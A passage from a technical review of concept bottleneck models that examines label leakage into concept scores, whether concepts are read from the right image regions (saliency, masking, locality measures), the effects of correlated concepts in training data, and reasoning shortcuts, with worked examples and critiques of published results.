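The paper mostly reports a different measure, the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting as half. Half of the "yes" cases have both concepts positive and half have one. Half of the "no" cases have one positive and half have none. Ranking by the number of positive concepts therefore puts the "yes" case ahead unless both cases have exactly one, which happens a quarter of the time:

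$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac34+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=0.875$$

A network that the researchers trained on the two true concepts got exactly these results, an accuracy of 75% and an AUC of 0.875. The paper, however, gives the maximum possible accuracy as about 83%, on the reasoning that two concepts supply two thirds of the information and that guessing the third adds half of the remaining third. This calculation is wrong because the third concept matters only when the first two disagree. The error understates the paper's finding. The jointly trained model with two concepts had an AUC of 0.999, and its accuracy stayed above 90% at every weight on the concept loss up to 0.1, more than 15 points above the true maximum of 75%.

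The researchers then looked for the missing information in the two scores. Each score identified its own concept almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, but also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for an unrelated score. Even when the model had all three concepts, each score predicted the other two with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67. These figures are consistent with a small amount of label information in every score, since a score that ranked inputs first by its own concept and then by the label would get 0.625.

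A natural remedy is to add an unnamed score that the model can use for whatever the concept list omits. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this and reported that it failed, because the unnamed score predicted the third concept with an average AUC of 0.4, plus or minus 0.4. This is weaker evidence of failure than it appears, because an unnamed score can point in either direction, and an AUC near 0 means that it ranks the cases perfectly in reverse. If the range is a standard deviation, the unnamed score must have tracked the third concept strongly in many runs, sometimes in reverse. The two named scores still predicted the third concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, so the remedy reduced the leakage without removing it.

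Mahinpei and colleagues also suggested using leakage as a sign that the concept list needs work. In their last example, shoppers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. About half of all grapefruit and half of all apples sell, so the concepts "is grapefruit" and "is apple" don't help predict sales. If soft scores did much better than hard ones, that would suggest splitting the concepts into narrower ones, such as "acidic grapefruit" and "small apple", which predict sales perfectly.

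### Concepts that are uncorrelated but not pure

Concept whitening, another proposed safeguard, makes a network's internal dimensions uncorrelated and rotates them so that chosen dimensions line up with named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on the task of deciding whether a digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left out "is 3".

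Most runs aligned only one of the two concepts well, so the researchers examined a run that had aligned both and had passed all three purity checks that the method's inventors proposed. A small probe network could identify any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy from the full output of any single dimension.

This is possible for two reasons. First, the purity checks reduce each dimension to one number per image, but the dimension is a grid of numbers covering the image, which can hold much more information. Second, uncorrelated quantities can still be closely related. For example, if $u$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $u$ and $u^2$ have zero correlation, even though $u$ determines $u^2$. But the 95% figure probably overstates the practical problem, because the final layer of this network received only an average over each grid and so couldn't use everything the probe could.

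### Reading the weights as an explanation

Many concept bottleneck models use a linear label predictor so that people can read its weights as reasons. A large positive weight from "curved beak" to a species should mean that a curved beak is evidence for that species. Leakage undermines this reading because the weight applies to the concept's score, which may carry information about more than the beak. In the cat-and-dog example, the model classifies the animals correctly with weights of +4 on fur and −4 on tail. Reading those weights as reasons would lead someone to conclude, falsely, that fur is evidence for a cat and a tail is evidence against one.

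The experiments contain milder versions of this. In the whitening test, the final layer gave a weight of 0.874 to the dimension for "is 1" and 0.056 to the one for "is 2", though both facts determine the answer equally well. In the three-concept task, the first concept seemed to matter more than it did. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that even if a model's score for "increase in tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, tremors themselves may not be strongly associated with the disease in the data.

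Margeloiu and colleagues looked for the same effect in the bird models. They used integrated gradients, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each concept contributed to the predicted species. They then measured how well these contributions agreed between models, using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect agreement.

| Models compared | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Oracle and sequential | 0.47 |
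| Oracle and joint | 0.24 |
| Sequential and joint | 0.07 |

They concluded that the models use their concepts to bring in information about the label. The low agreement is consistent with that, but it could have another cause. The 112 bird attributes overlap heavily, and many different sets of weights can identify the same species, so two models could rely on different attributes without any leakage. The paper doesn't report how well two oracles agree when they start from different random weights, which is needed to rule this out.

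Espinosa Zarlenga later made a comparison of this kind on a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting point shared an average of 4.45 of their five most heavily weighted concepts for each species. A model with 500 extra unnamed scores, which left ample room for leakage, shared 4.31 of its top five with a non-leaky model, but only when training also penalised wrong labels after every concept was corrected. Without that penalty, the overlap fell to 2.01. Leakage doesn't always distort the weights, but nobody can tell from the weights alone whether it has. The overlap also measures only which concepts rank highest, and the leaky model's better accuracy still came from something other than the 22 concepts.

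### From small tasks to larger models

Most of these demonstrations used small networks on data that the researchers had designed to expose leakage. They show that concept scores can carry extra information even when the concept predictor never sees a label, but not how much will leak in a large network trained on photographs. In the two-feature task, changing one squashing function moved label accuracy by six points, and a different architecture or training schedule could matter as much. A large network might push all the "yes" images close together and leave little variation to exploit, or its richer features might leave more. The sequential experiments also trained a new label predictor on the scores, so it could learn to use any information they contained. An independently trained label predictor learns from the true concepts instead, so it can't learn to use the extra information in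 the scores.

Tests on more realistic data show the same effect, though its size varies. Havasi and colleagues compared soft models on hospital records, where the label is a warning score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Jointly trained models predicted the score correctly 48.0% of the time, against 45.9% for independently trained ones. The gap was wider on the birds, where a joint model with a concept loss weight of 0.01 reached 82.1% and the independent model 72.8%. That joint model got all 112 concepts right on only 0.1% of photographs, compared with 48.1% for the independent model. This measure is strict, because a single wrong concept counts as a failure. If 3% of concepts were wrong at random, only about 3% of photographs would be entirely right. The stronger evidence is that the sequential and joint models continued to misidentify birds after every concept had been corrected.

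Havasi and colleagues attribute these gaps to relationships between concepts rather than to missing concepts, because they consider both concept lists complete. A predictor that scores "fur" and "scales" separately can give each a probability of 0.5, but it can't represent that an animal has exactly one of the two. A label predictor can learn to make up for this if it is trained on soft scores, but not if it receives hard values. Part of what counts as leakage may therefore be the model's legitimate uncertainty about a concept, which a person might well want it to use.

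Parisini and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal the problem. They trained two models on computer-generated images of coloured shapes, weighting the concept loss ten times more heavily in one than in the other. Both models predicted every concept and every label correctly. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points, even though its scores already rounded to the true values. On the bird photographs and a set of skin-lesion images, models with more leakage by their measure also tended to do worse after corrections, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.49 respectively. Increasing the weight on the concept loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

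## The view that concepts are read from the wrong part of the input

Another group of critics argues that concept predictors often reach the right answer from other parts of the bird or from the background, so users may learn little from a score about the part it names. For example, a "curved beak" score may follow the colour of the crown. Leakage tests measure what a score contains, and this one need not leak, so the tests won't flag it and remedies for leakage won't fix it.

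### Heat maps for wings, legs and bills

The early evidence came from saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its influence on a chosen score. Margeloiu and colleagues made such maps for the bird models using three methods. The simplest computes the gradient, which is how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several copies of the photograph, each with random noise added. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image $b$, which can be random noise, blends it gradually into the photograph $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way. The importance of pixel $a$ for concept $j$ is

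$$(x_a-b_a)\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_j\big(b+t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_a}\,dt$$

where $g_j$ is the score for that concept. Over all pixels, these values add up to the difference between the concept's score on the photograph and its score on the baseline.

The bird dataset splits "wing pattern" into separate yes-or-no concepts such as solid, spotted and striped. The researchers made a map for each concept and averaged the maps. They used only training photographs for which both the joint and independent models predicted the displayed concepts correctly.

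The "wing pattern" maps cover the whole bird. The "leg color" maps miss the leg with all three methods, and the "bill shape" maps also concentrate outside the bill. Independent training gives no better maps than joint training, even though the same paper recommends it as possibly the only way to make these models work as intended. Shielding the concept predictor from label errors does not make it rely on the wing rather than the rest of the bird.

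The evidence is too weak to support Margeloiu and colleagues' conclusion that the concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Their paper shows selected photographs without measuring how often the maps miss the relevant part, and a map that covers the whole bird includes the wing. Integrated gradients also attributes the difference in score between a photograph and noise to the pixels, so pixels that merely show a bird can account for much of that difference. The researchers themselves suspected that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to bottleneck models and called for better ones.

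### Comparing heat maps with marked body parts

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned heat maps into a benchmark. The bird dataset records the positions of 15 body parts. For each photograph that has a given concept, the researchers found the hottest point on the concept's heat map, drew a box of 90 by 90 pixels around it, and checked whether the box contained the right part. If $I_j$ is the set of photographs with concept $j$, the "concept trustworthiness score" is

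$$S=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}\mathbf 1\{\text{the box for } j \text{ in } x \text{ contains the part}\}$$

Standard models had trustworthiness scores of 19% to 26% with five convolutional networks and 12% to 14% with three vision transformers. The transformer with the best species accuracy, 81.5%, had the lowest score, 11.7%. Models with hard concepts scored between 10% and 28%, so rounding the concept scores, a common remedy for leakage, made little difference.

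If the images were 224 pixels on each side, the usual size for such networks, a randomly placed box would contain a part near the middle about 16% of the time by chance, since $(90/224)^2\approx 0.16$. The convolutional networks did slightly better than that and the transformers slightly worse. A result at or below chance could mean that the model does not use the part, or that the heat map does not accurately show what the model uses.

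In one example, the map for "gray forehead" peaked on the bird's underparts. When Huang and colleagues removed the bird's head from the photograph, the predicted probability of a gray forehead fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. They suspected that the cause was average pooling, in which the network averages its features over all positions in the image before it scores the concepts. After this step, the concept predictor has no information about which features came from the forehead.

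The benchmark's results depend heavily on the set-up, so the low scores of 2024 are not a fixed property of concept bottleneck models. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark with CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, using a slightly different heat-map method and labels for individual photographs instead of species. On the birds, sequential models scored 56.2%, joint models 53.1% and CEMs 47.2%. With an older convolutional version of CLIP, the sequential score fell to 38.2%. Huang and colleagues' proposed improvement originally scored 42% to 70%, far above the standard models, but in the main rerun it scored 27.6%, about half the sequential model's score. Even for the sequential and joint models in the main rerun, the heat map missed the right part in almost half the cases.

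### Three measures of locality

Raman and colleagues changed the image and recorded the effect on the score, without using heat maps. They define a concept's local region, $R_j(x)$, as a smallest set of input features that can fully predict concept $j$. For a concept that describes the whole bird, such as its size, the region is the whole image, so every predictor trivially respects locality.

The definition can pick out the wrong region. Among the four invented birds, a yellow crown perfectly predicts a curved beak, so the crown also qualifies as a smallest sufficient region for the curved beak. In practice, the researchers avoid this problem by taking the region from the marked position of the part or object.

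Their first measure, "locality leakage", is the largest change in the score that anyone can cause without touching the region:

$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'\,:\,x'=x \text{ on } R_j(x)}\big|g_j(x')-g_j(x)\big|$$

The researchers search for the worst $x'$ by repeatedly nudging the pixels outside the region in the direction that changes the score most. Despite its name, this measure doesn't test for leakage as defined here.

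The second, "locality intervention", uses only real inputs. It compares $x$ with the input $x'$ in the dataset $D$ that has the same true value for the concept but the most different score:

$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'\in D\,:\,c'_j=c_j}\big|g_j(x')-g_j(x)\big|$$

The third, "locality masking", covers up part of the image. Let $M_i(x)$ be the image with the region of concept $i$ blanked out, and let $S_j$ be the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with that of $j$. The two quantities are

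$$\text{relevant}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|g_j(M_j(x))-g_j(x)\big|,\qquad \text{irrelevant}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i\in S_j}\big|g_j(M_i(x))-g_j(x)\big|$$

A model that respects locality should have a high relevant value and a low irrelevant one.

The leaky beak predictor and the crown predictor for the invented birds show how the measures differ. For a photograph of an A, which the leaky predictor scores at 0.95, the "curved beak" score changes as follows:

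| Change | Leaky beak predictor | Crown predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Worst change outside the beak | 0 | 1 |
| Another bird with a curved beak | 0.10 | 0 |
| Beak masked | up to 0.90 | 0 |
| Wing or breast masked | 0 | 0 |

The second measure ranks the two predictors in the wrong order because it doesn't hold the beak fixed. It penalises any variation among birds with curved beaks, including variation in the beak itself. Masking identifies the crown predictor, but only because masking the beak doesn't change that predictor's score. No mask covers the crown, since the crown isn't a named concept.

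### Squares and triangles

Raman and colleagues first used artificial scenes with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a square or a triangle. The concepts describe which shape is at each position. The shapes are independent of one another, so the network cannot use the shape at one position as a shortcut for predicting the shape at another.

All the networks reached perfect accuracy on concepts and labels, but locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every case. It exceeded 0.9 in networks with seven layers, where changes outside a shape's region could move the shape's score across almost the entire scale. Leakage remained near 1 at seven layers when the researchers held the number of parameters or the receptive field constant, so they attributed it to depth. The effect of depth may be specific to convolutional networks. In small fully connected networks, leakage ranged from 0.47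 to 0.97 but did not rise consistently with depth.

Several attempted cures failed:

- **Stopping training early:** No stopping point gave both perfect accuracy and low leakage. Networks trained for 30 or more epochs had perfect concept accuracy and leakage of at least 0.9.
- **Weight decay**, which penalises large weights, brought leakage down to about 0.5, but only at the expense of accuracy.
- **Adversarial training**, which includes deliberately disruptive images in the training set, left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9.
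- **A side channel**, which others had proposed as a remedy for ordinary leakage, made little difference.

One objection is that most deep networks are vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes, so the result may have nothing to do with concepts. Raman and colleagues reply that penalising large changes still left some images with only slight alterations and leakage near 1. They also offer the other two measures as milder tests. Neither reply removes the objection, because ordinary adversarial vulnerability produces the same slight but effective alterations. Seven-layer networks also had leakage above 0.9 in scenes with only one shape, where everything outside the region is background, so the network can't be inferring the shape from another concept.

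The paper's masking values also support the objection. The seven-layer network with a leakage of 1.000 has a relevant masking value of 0.500 and an irrelevant one of only 0.052. A network that relies on the right shape would be expected to have a relevant value of 0.5, because without the shape it can only guess between two equally common answers. However, the caption says that the researchers did not run the masking test on these scenes, so it is unclear what these values measure. If the column headings are right, the network normally used the correct region, although an adversary could still fool it through the background. An earlier version, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?* (2024), warned that concept-based explanations "may be fragile to changes outside their localities". The adversarial results support that warning better than they support the claim that the model normally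 uses the wrong region.

### Masking parts of birds and everyday objects

For photographs, the researchers relied mainly on masking. In the bird images, they blacked out a disc around the marked part, with a radius of up to 30% of the image width, but left pixels closer to another part visible. They also used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, where each concept was whether one of ten objects, such as a bowl or a spoon, was present. There they blacked out the box around the object.

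With the standard model, masking the relevant part of the bird changed the score by 0.113 on average, and masking an irrelevant part changed it by almost as much, 0.107. In the everyday scenes, masking the relevant object changed the score by 0.144 on average, about one and a half times the 0.095 change from masking another object.

The comparison between these numbers is more informative than their size. The formula averages over all concepts, and most bird concepts are absent from any given photograph. Suppose a perfectly local model's score for a concept fell from 1 to 0 whenever a mask hid a concept that was present, and stayed at 0 for absent concepts. Its relevant value would equal the share of concepts that are present, which is far below 1. The standard model's irrelevant value is a clearer sign of trouble, because it should be near zero but is almost as high as the relevant value.

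Raman and colleagues show a bird whose "tail colour" score stays the same after they mask the tail. They infer that the model predicts the tail colour from the body or head. But a birder would also guess from the rest of the bird if a branch hid the tail. The people who labelled the dataset seem to have guessed this way too. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of little more than a bird's head, for which a crowdworker marked attributes of the body and tail. The class-level labels require such guesses because they are the same whether or not the tail is visible.

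Raman and colleagues accept that models may learn this because parts are hidden, but argue that a score based on correlations is less robust and no longer reflects whether the concept is present. This is a good reply if the score is meant to explain a decision. A user who sees a score of 0.9 for "white tail" can't tell whether the model detected the tail or inferred it from other features, whereas the crowdworkers could record that a part was not visible.

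Still, masking the tail can't distinguish a model that ignores the tail from one that uses it when visible and falls back on the body when it's hidden. The second kind of model should barely react when a mask covers the belly but leaves the tail visible. The standard model reacted strongly to such masks, so falling back on other parts can't fully explain its behavior.

The rest could be a reaction to the mask itself, since no training photograph contains a black disc. Raman and colleagues repeated the test with the average colour of the training images and got similar results. Masking the belly, for instance, affected scores for the back and forehead about as much as scores for the belly. This rules out an effect specific to black, but a patch of average colour is also unlike anything in the training data.

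The irrelevant masks help more, because they show how much any mask disturbs the model. If that disturbance accounts for 0.107 of the change, only 0.006 is left for the part itself. A model could produce both numbers if it is sensitive to masks in general and also relies on other parts when the relevant one is hidden. The masking test therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores a visible tail. Swapping in a tail of another colour would show whether it does, but neither Raman and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tried this.

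### Scores that barely move

Raman and colleagues were more hopeful about two newer designs, CEMs and probabilistic models that express uncertainty by representing each concept as a distribution over vectors. They call these "a potential panacea" and recommend them to practitioners because, they argue, richer representations help a model tell concepts apart. On the artificial scenes, locality leakage fell from 1.000 to 0.724 with CEMs and to 0.635 with probabilistic models, but the masking results seem less encouraging.

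| Images and masked region | Standard model | CEM | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, relevant part | 0.113 | 0.035 | 0.008 |
| Birds, irrelevant part | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes, relevant object | 0.144 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Everyday scenes, irrelevant object | 0.095 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Shapes, relevant shape | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0.384 |
| Shapes, irrelevant shape | 0.052 | 0.355 | 0.329 |

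The irrelevant values for photographs are low, as they should be, but so are the relevant ones. By the paper's criterion, a good model responds strongly when the concept's region is masked, but neither design does so on the birds. The probabilistic model distinguishes between the two masks in everyday scenes, but only very slightly. On the artificial shapes, if the figures are what they appear to be, both designs respond to the wrong shape almost as much as to the right one and do much worse than the standard model. The recommendation is therefore based on a drop in adversarial sensitivity that still leaves it high.

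Saralajew and colleagues interpret the CEM and probabilistic results on birds as showing that the models are insensitive to the concept's region, and their own test supports this for CEMs. They blurred the relevant part only for concepts that were present, so that absent concepts would not lower the average change. The CEM's concept score fell by 0.034, which was 0.017 more than with a random mask but only 0.003 more than with an unrelated part. Blurring the relevant part still changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The prediction can change while the concept score stays almost the same because it depends on the CEM's vectors.

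One possible defence is that probabilities near 0 or 1 barely move even when the logit changes a lot. A logit can fall from 8 to 4 while the probability only drops from 0.9997 to 0.98. Yan and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring logits. They also compare removing each part with removing regions of about the same size elsewhere on the same object, filling the gap with the image's average colour. If the part made no difference, removing it would lower the score more than removing the control regions in about half of the cases. For CEMs, this happened in 67.7% of cases on real birds, 53.8% on celebrity faces, 51.3% on parts of everyday objects and 82.8% on computer-generated birds. CEM scores on real birds therefore depend somewhat on the right part, but a user could not count on this for any particular photograph.

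The same experiments show that a heat map can highlight the right place without the concept's score depending on that place. Yan and colleagues trained their own model on the birds with and without an extra objective that matched the features at each marked part to the concept for that part. The objective raised the trustworthiness score from 17.8% to 96.5%, while concept accuracy hardly changed. But the share of cases in which removing the right part had the larger effect rose only from 66.3% to 67.4%. In a deep network, features at the forehead's position can encode information from the rest of the bird, so a peak there doesn't show that the model used the forehead. Training the model directly to respond to the removal of the right part instead raised the share to 95.2%, but the trustworthiness score was only 23.5%.

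## The view that it depends on the data and the labels

Some researchers blame the failures on the training data, not the bottleneck. If every training photograph with a curved beak also shows a yellow crown, the network can't distinguish which of the two the label "curved beak" refers to. Most of the disappointing heat maps came from bird photographs, where the attributes of a species always occur together and the labels may describe parts that the photograph doesn't show. If these researchers are right, the same kind of model should learn the intended concepts from better data.

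### Playing cards and chest X-rays

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this with artificial pictures of three playing cards. Each concept is one card, such as the four of clubs, and the label is the type of hand in Three Card Poker. Every card that the labels mention is visible. The researchers made three sets of 10,000 pictures:

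- **Random hands** contain any three of the 52 cards.
- **Balanced hands** make each type of hand about equally common, so some cards appear together more often than others.
- **Fixed hands** use only 11 cards and one combination for each of the six types of hand. Every pair, for example, consists of the five of clubs, the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts.

They then made heat maps by passing each concept's score back through the layers of the network and dividing it among the pixels. They measured what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct card. An even split would put 33% on each.

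| Model and training pictures | Concept accuracy | Positive relevance on the right card |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, random hands | 99.9% | 70–80% for most cards |
| Bottleneck, balanced hands | 99.9% | 70–80% for most cards |
| Bottleneck, fixed hands | 99.99% | low for most cards |
| Standard network, balanced hands | 50% | about 30–40% |

The models with the highest concept accuracy had the worst heat maps of the three bottleneck groups. The poor heat maps for the two and four of hearts are easy to explain, because these cards appear only in the fixed straight flush, so no picture shows one without the other. The four of clubs appears in two hands that share no other card, and its heat map did highlight the right card, as did the heat map for the four of spades.

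But the three of hearts, the four of diamonds and the five of diamonds are also the only cards shared by the hands they appear in, and their heat maps were poor. The data was enough to distinguish these cards from the others, but the network didn't learn to rely on them. With only six hands to tell apart, it could recognise the whole hand and infer the cards. So varied combinations seem to matter even when a smaller set would in principle be enough to tell the cards apart.

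Furby and colleagues conclude that models need both accurate labels and varied combinations of concepts. The card experiments support only the need for varied combinations, because the labels for the fixed hands are as accurate as the others. Testing the need for accurate labels would require adding mistakes to the card labels and retraining the models. The evidence also comes from heat maps, which Yan and colleagues later showed can peak in the right place even when the score doesn't depend on that place. Covering up individual cards would have been a stronger test.

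The results on real images were weaker. Furby and colleagues used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays with labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. They used 13 findings, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs, as concepts and counted uncertain findings as present. Concept accuracy was about 75%. Even for the best findings, just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the regions that radiologists had outlined. This figure isn't comparable with the one for cards because it is a share of the relevance on the whole image.

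They also trained models on a version built around the most common combination of three, four or five findings. Those models produced nearly the same heat map for every finding in an X-ray, while models trained on the original labels produced distinct maps. Yet for some findings, such as lung opacity, the models trained on the restricted version placed more relevance in the right region. The researchers suggest that a model that uses the same patch of lung for every finding will do well on a finding located in that patch.

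### Concepts that almost always occur together

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, controlled how often two concepts occurred together. They generated scenes of two to four objects, with six possible shapes as the concepts. In one series, they varied the correlation between a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) from 0 to 1. They then tested the networks on scenes in which all the shapes occurred independently.

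Accuracy stayed high throughout for the torus, but for the icosphere it began to drop at a correlation of about 0.9, or at a lower correlation with less training data. If each shape appears in half of the scenes, a correlation of 0.9 means that one scene in twenty still shows one shape without the other. When the training set was large, a fairly small number of these exceptions was enough to distinguish the two concepts.

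When two shapes always occurred together, the network often learned one and used it as a proxy for the other:

| Shapes that always occurred together | Accuracy on independent scenes | Another shape affected |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% and 43.1% | Sphere, 82.3% |
| Cone and cube | 99.8% and 45.1% | Cylinder, 80.7% |
| Sphere and cube | 78.4% and 66.1% | None below 90% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% and 72.0% | None below 90% |

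The torus and cone are probably easier to learn because their shapes are distinctive. Accuracy could also fall for a shape outside the pair. Heidemann and colleagues suspected that the cube and cylinder share visual features, and that the network fails to learn these features if it never has to recognise a cube. Training a separate network for each shape supported this explanation. With the cone and cube still paired, it raised accuracy for the cylinder by 18 points and left accuracy for the cube almost unchanged.

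The problem showed up when the researchers tested the model on scenes that contained only one of the two shapes, and when they deleted a shape from a scene. It did not show up on an ordinary test set, which had the same correlations as the training set. Giving more weight in training to scenes with only one of the two shapes helped somewhat. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. This method can't help when two concepts always occur together, because no scenes show one without the other.

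Heidemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the bird photographs. When two attributes were strongly correlated, the models were less accurate on birds that had only one of them. After the researchers edited the bill out of one photograph, the model still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape.

The results for German traffic signs were more confusing. The concepts "number 1" and "number 2" had a correlation of 0.64, and the models were less accurate on "number 2" when only one of the digits was present. This suggested that the models had learned the 1 properly and used it to predict the 2. But erasing the 1 barely changed either score, while erasing the 2 changed both. The models may have relied on several features at once, and comparing two concepts can't separate their effects.

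### More combinations, and a bound on the error of a proxy

Raman and colleagues varied the number of concept combinations in the training data instead of changing one pair. They trained models on 25% to 100% of the combinations in the eight-shape scenes, the bird photographs and the COCO everyday scenes. Their "locality intervention" measure is the largest difference in score between images with the same true concept. Training on half of the combinations was enough to reduce it to 0.06 for the eight-shape scenes and 0.14 for the birds and everyday scenes.

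The result is consistent with the view that varied data help, but removing combinations also removed images. In the bird data, all photographs of a species share the same labels, so leaving out half of the combinations means leaving out about half of the species. Separating the effect of variety from that of quantity would require a training set of constant size. This measure also cannot show that the scores come from the right part of the image.

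Raman and colleagues also give a theorem about how well a model can predict a concept without looking at it. Suppose the model already knows some other concepts perfectly, and that these provide $s$ cues, such as "if the wing is red, the beak is curved". Each cue applies to at least a share $\beta$ of the images and is wrong at most a share $\alpha$ of the times it applies. There is then a predictor that uses only the known concepts, with

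$$\text{error}\le \alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

The predictor checks the cues in order, follows the first one that applies, and guesses "no" if none does. The first term covers mistakes made by following a cue, and the second covers images to which no cue applies. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.5$ and $s=5$, the bound is

$$0.05+0.5^5=0.05+0.031\approx 0.08$$

The model could therefore be right about the beak on 92% of images without using the beak at all.

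However, the proof multiplies the probabilities that the cues don't apply, which requires them to be independent. The theorem doesn't state this condition, and the bound can fail without it. Suppose the five cues are copies of one another, so that on half of the images none applies, and that on those images the beak is equally likely to be curved or straight. The best possible error is then

$$0.5\times 0.05+0.5\times 0.5=0.275$$

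Assuming the cues are independent makes the worked example less interesting, because all five must then give the same answer, and a predictor that always gave that answer would meet the same bound. Any two independent cues would both apply to a quarter of the images. If they gave opposite answers, one of them would be wrong on every one of those images, far more often than $\alpha=0.05$ allows.

If two concepts agree on 95% of images, using the label of one to predict the other gives a 5% error. The icosphere experiment shows that a network may do something similar.

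### When only one set of concepts fits

Marconato, Passerini and Teso made the view more precise in their work on GlanceNets. They assumed that a set of underlying factors, such as shape and size, generates each image. They called a model's concepts aligned with these factors if each concept varies with one factor in a simple way and does not vary with the others. Their model learns both to reconstruct the image and to predict the label. To limit leakage, it rejects inputs unlike those it was trained on.

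A network can reliably learn the right concepts only if no other set of concepts fits the training data equally well. Researchers call these alternatives "reasoning shortcuts", and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) is an introduction to the subject. The term comes from work on neuro-symbolic models, in which people usually supply the rule that connects concepts to labels and the network learns the concepts from the labels alone. For example, a driving model might confuse pedestrians with red lights because the rule is to stop for both.

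A small case from Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, can be worked out by hand. A network sees pairs of handwritten digits and learns to read each digit as a number from 0 to 4. It knows that the label is the sum of the two numbers, but the training set contains only four kinds of pair:

$$0+0=0,\qquad 0+1=1,\qquad 2+3=5,\qquad 2+4=6$$

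Write $r_d$ for the number that the network reads when it sees the digit $d$. The first two sums force $r_0=0$ and $r_1=1$. The other two require only that $r_3=5-r_2$ and $r_4=6-r_2$. Since no number can exceed 4, $r_2$ can be 2, 3 or 4, which leaves three possible readings:

| Digit in the picture | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First wrong reading | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
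| Second wrong reading | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

All three readings give the right sum for every training pair. The two wrong readings give sums of 5 and 3, instead of 7, for the new pair (3, 4).

Telling the network the true value of a single 2, 3 or 4 rules out both wrong readings, because any one of these labels fixes $r_2$. Labelling every 0 and 1 in the dataset leaves both possible, so which concepts have labels matters more than how many labels there are. Adding the sum $3+4=7$ to the dataset also rules out both wrong readings, as does requiring different digits to have different readings. Takemura and colleagues prove that in favourable cases the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of wrong readings. But they show that checking whether a set of constraints leaves only the intended reading is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

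### Learning the rule as well

A concept bottleneck model usually has to learn the rule as well as the concepts, which allows many more wrong solutions. For the task of deciding whether two digits from 0 to 4 have an odd sum, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 wrong solutions when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it. The totals depend on which solutions one counts as distinct, but the gap widens as the range of digits grows.

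They also prove when a model must learn the intended concepts and rule. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
2. The true concepts determine the label without ambiguity.
3. The label predictor can't become more confident by hedging between two sets of concepts that lead to different labels.

Under these assumptions, it is enough to check the solutions that map each combination of true concepts to exactly one reading. If none of those is a shortcut, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and rule, up to reordering and recoding.

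Experiments on handwritten digits are fairly consistent with this. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model without concept labels, then matched its concepts to the digits as well as they could. They tested the rule by giving the label predictor the true digits. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Labels | Concepts | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
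| Is the sum odd? | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

Addition over all pairs of digits has no shortcuts if the model reads each digit separately, and the model learned the digits without being told what they were. The odd-or-even task uses the same kind of images but allows many shortcuts, and the model merged different digits into the same concept. Even for addition, success depended on an extra training term that encouraged the model to spread its predictions over the possible concepts. Without it, the model predicted the labels just as accurately, but its score fell to 0.74 for the concepts and 0.37 for the rule. A task without shortcuts therefore does not guarantee that a model will learn the right concepts if training ends short of a perfect fit.

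Most concept bottleneck models receive concept labels. In this theory, complete labels rule out wrong concepts but don't determine the rule that maps concepts to the final label. Bortolotti and colleagues showed this using the version of the odd-or-even task that omits pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. They supplied concept labels, examples that paired true digits with the right answer ("rule labels"), or both. The table gives the F1 score for the final label.

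| Extra labels | Kinds of pair seen in training | Kinds of pair not seen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

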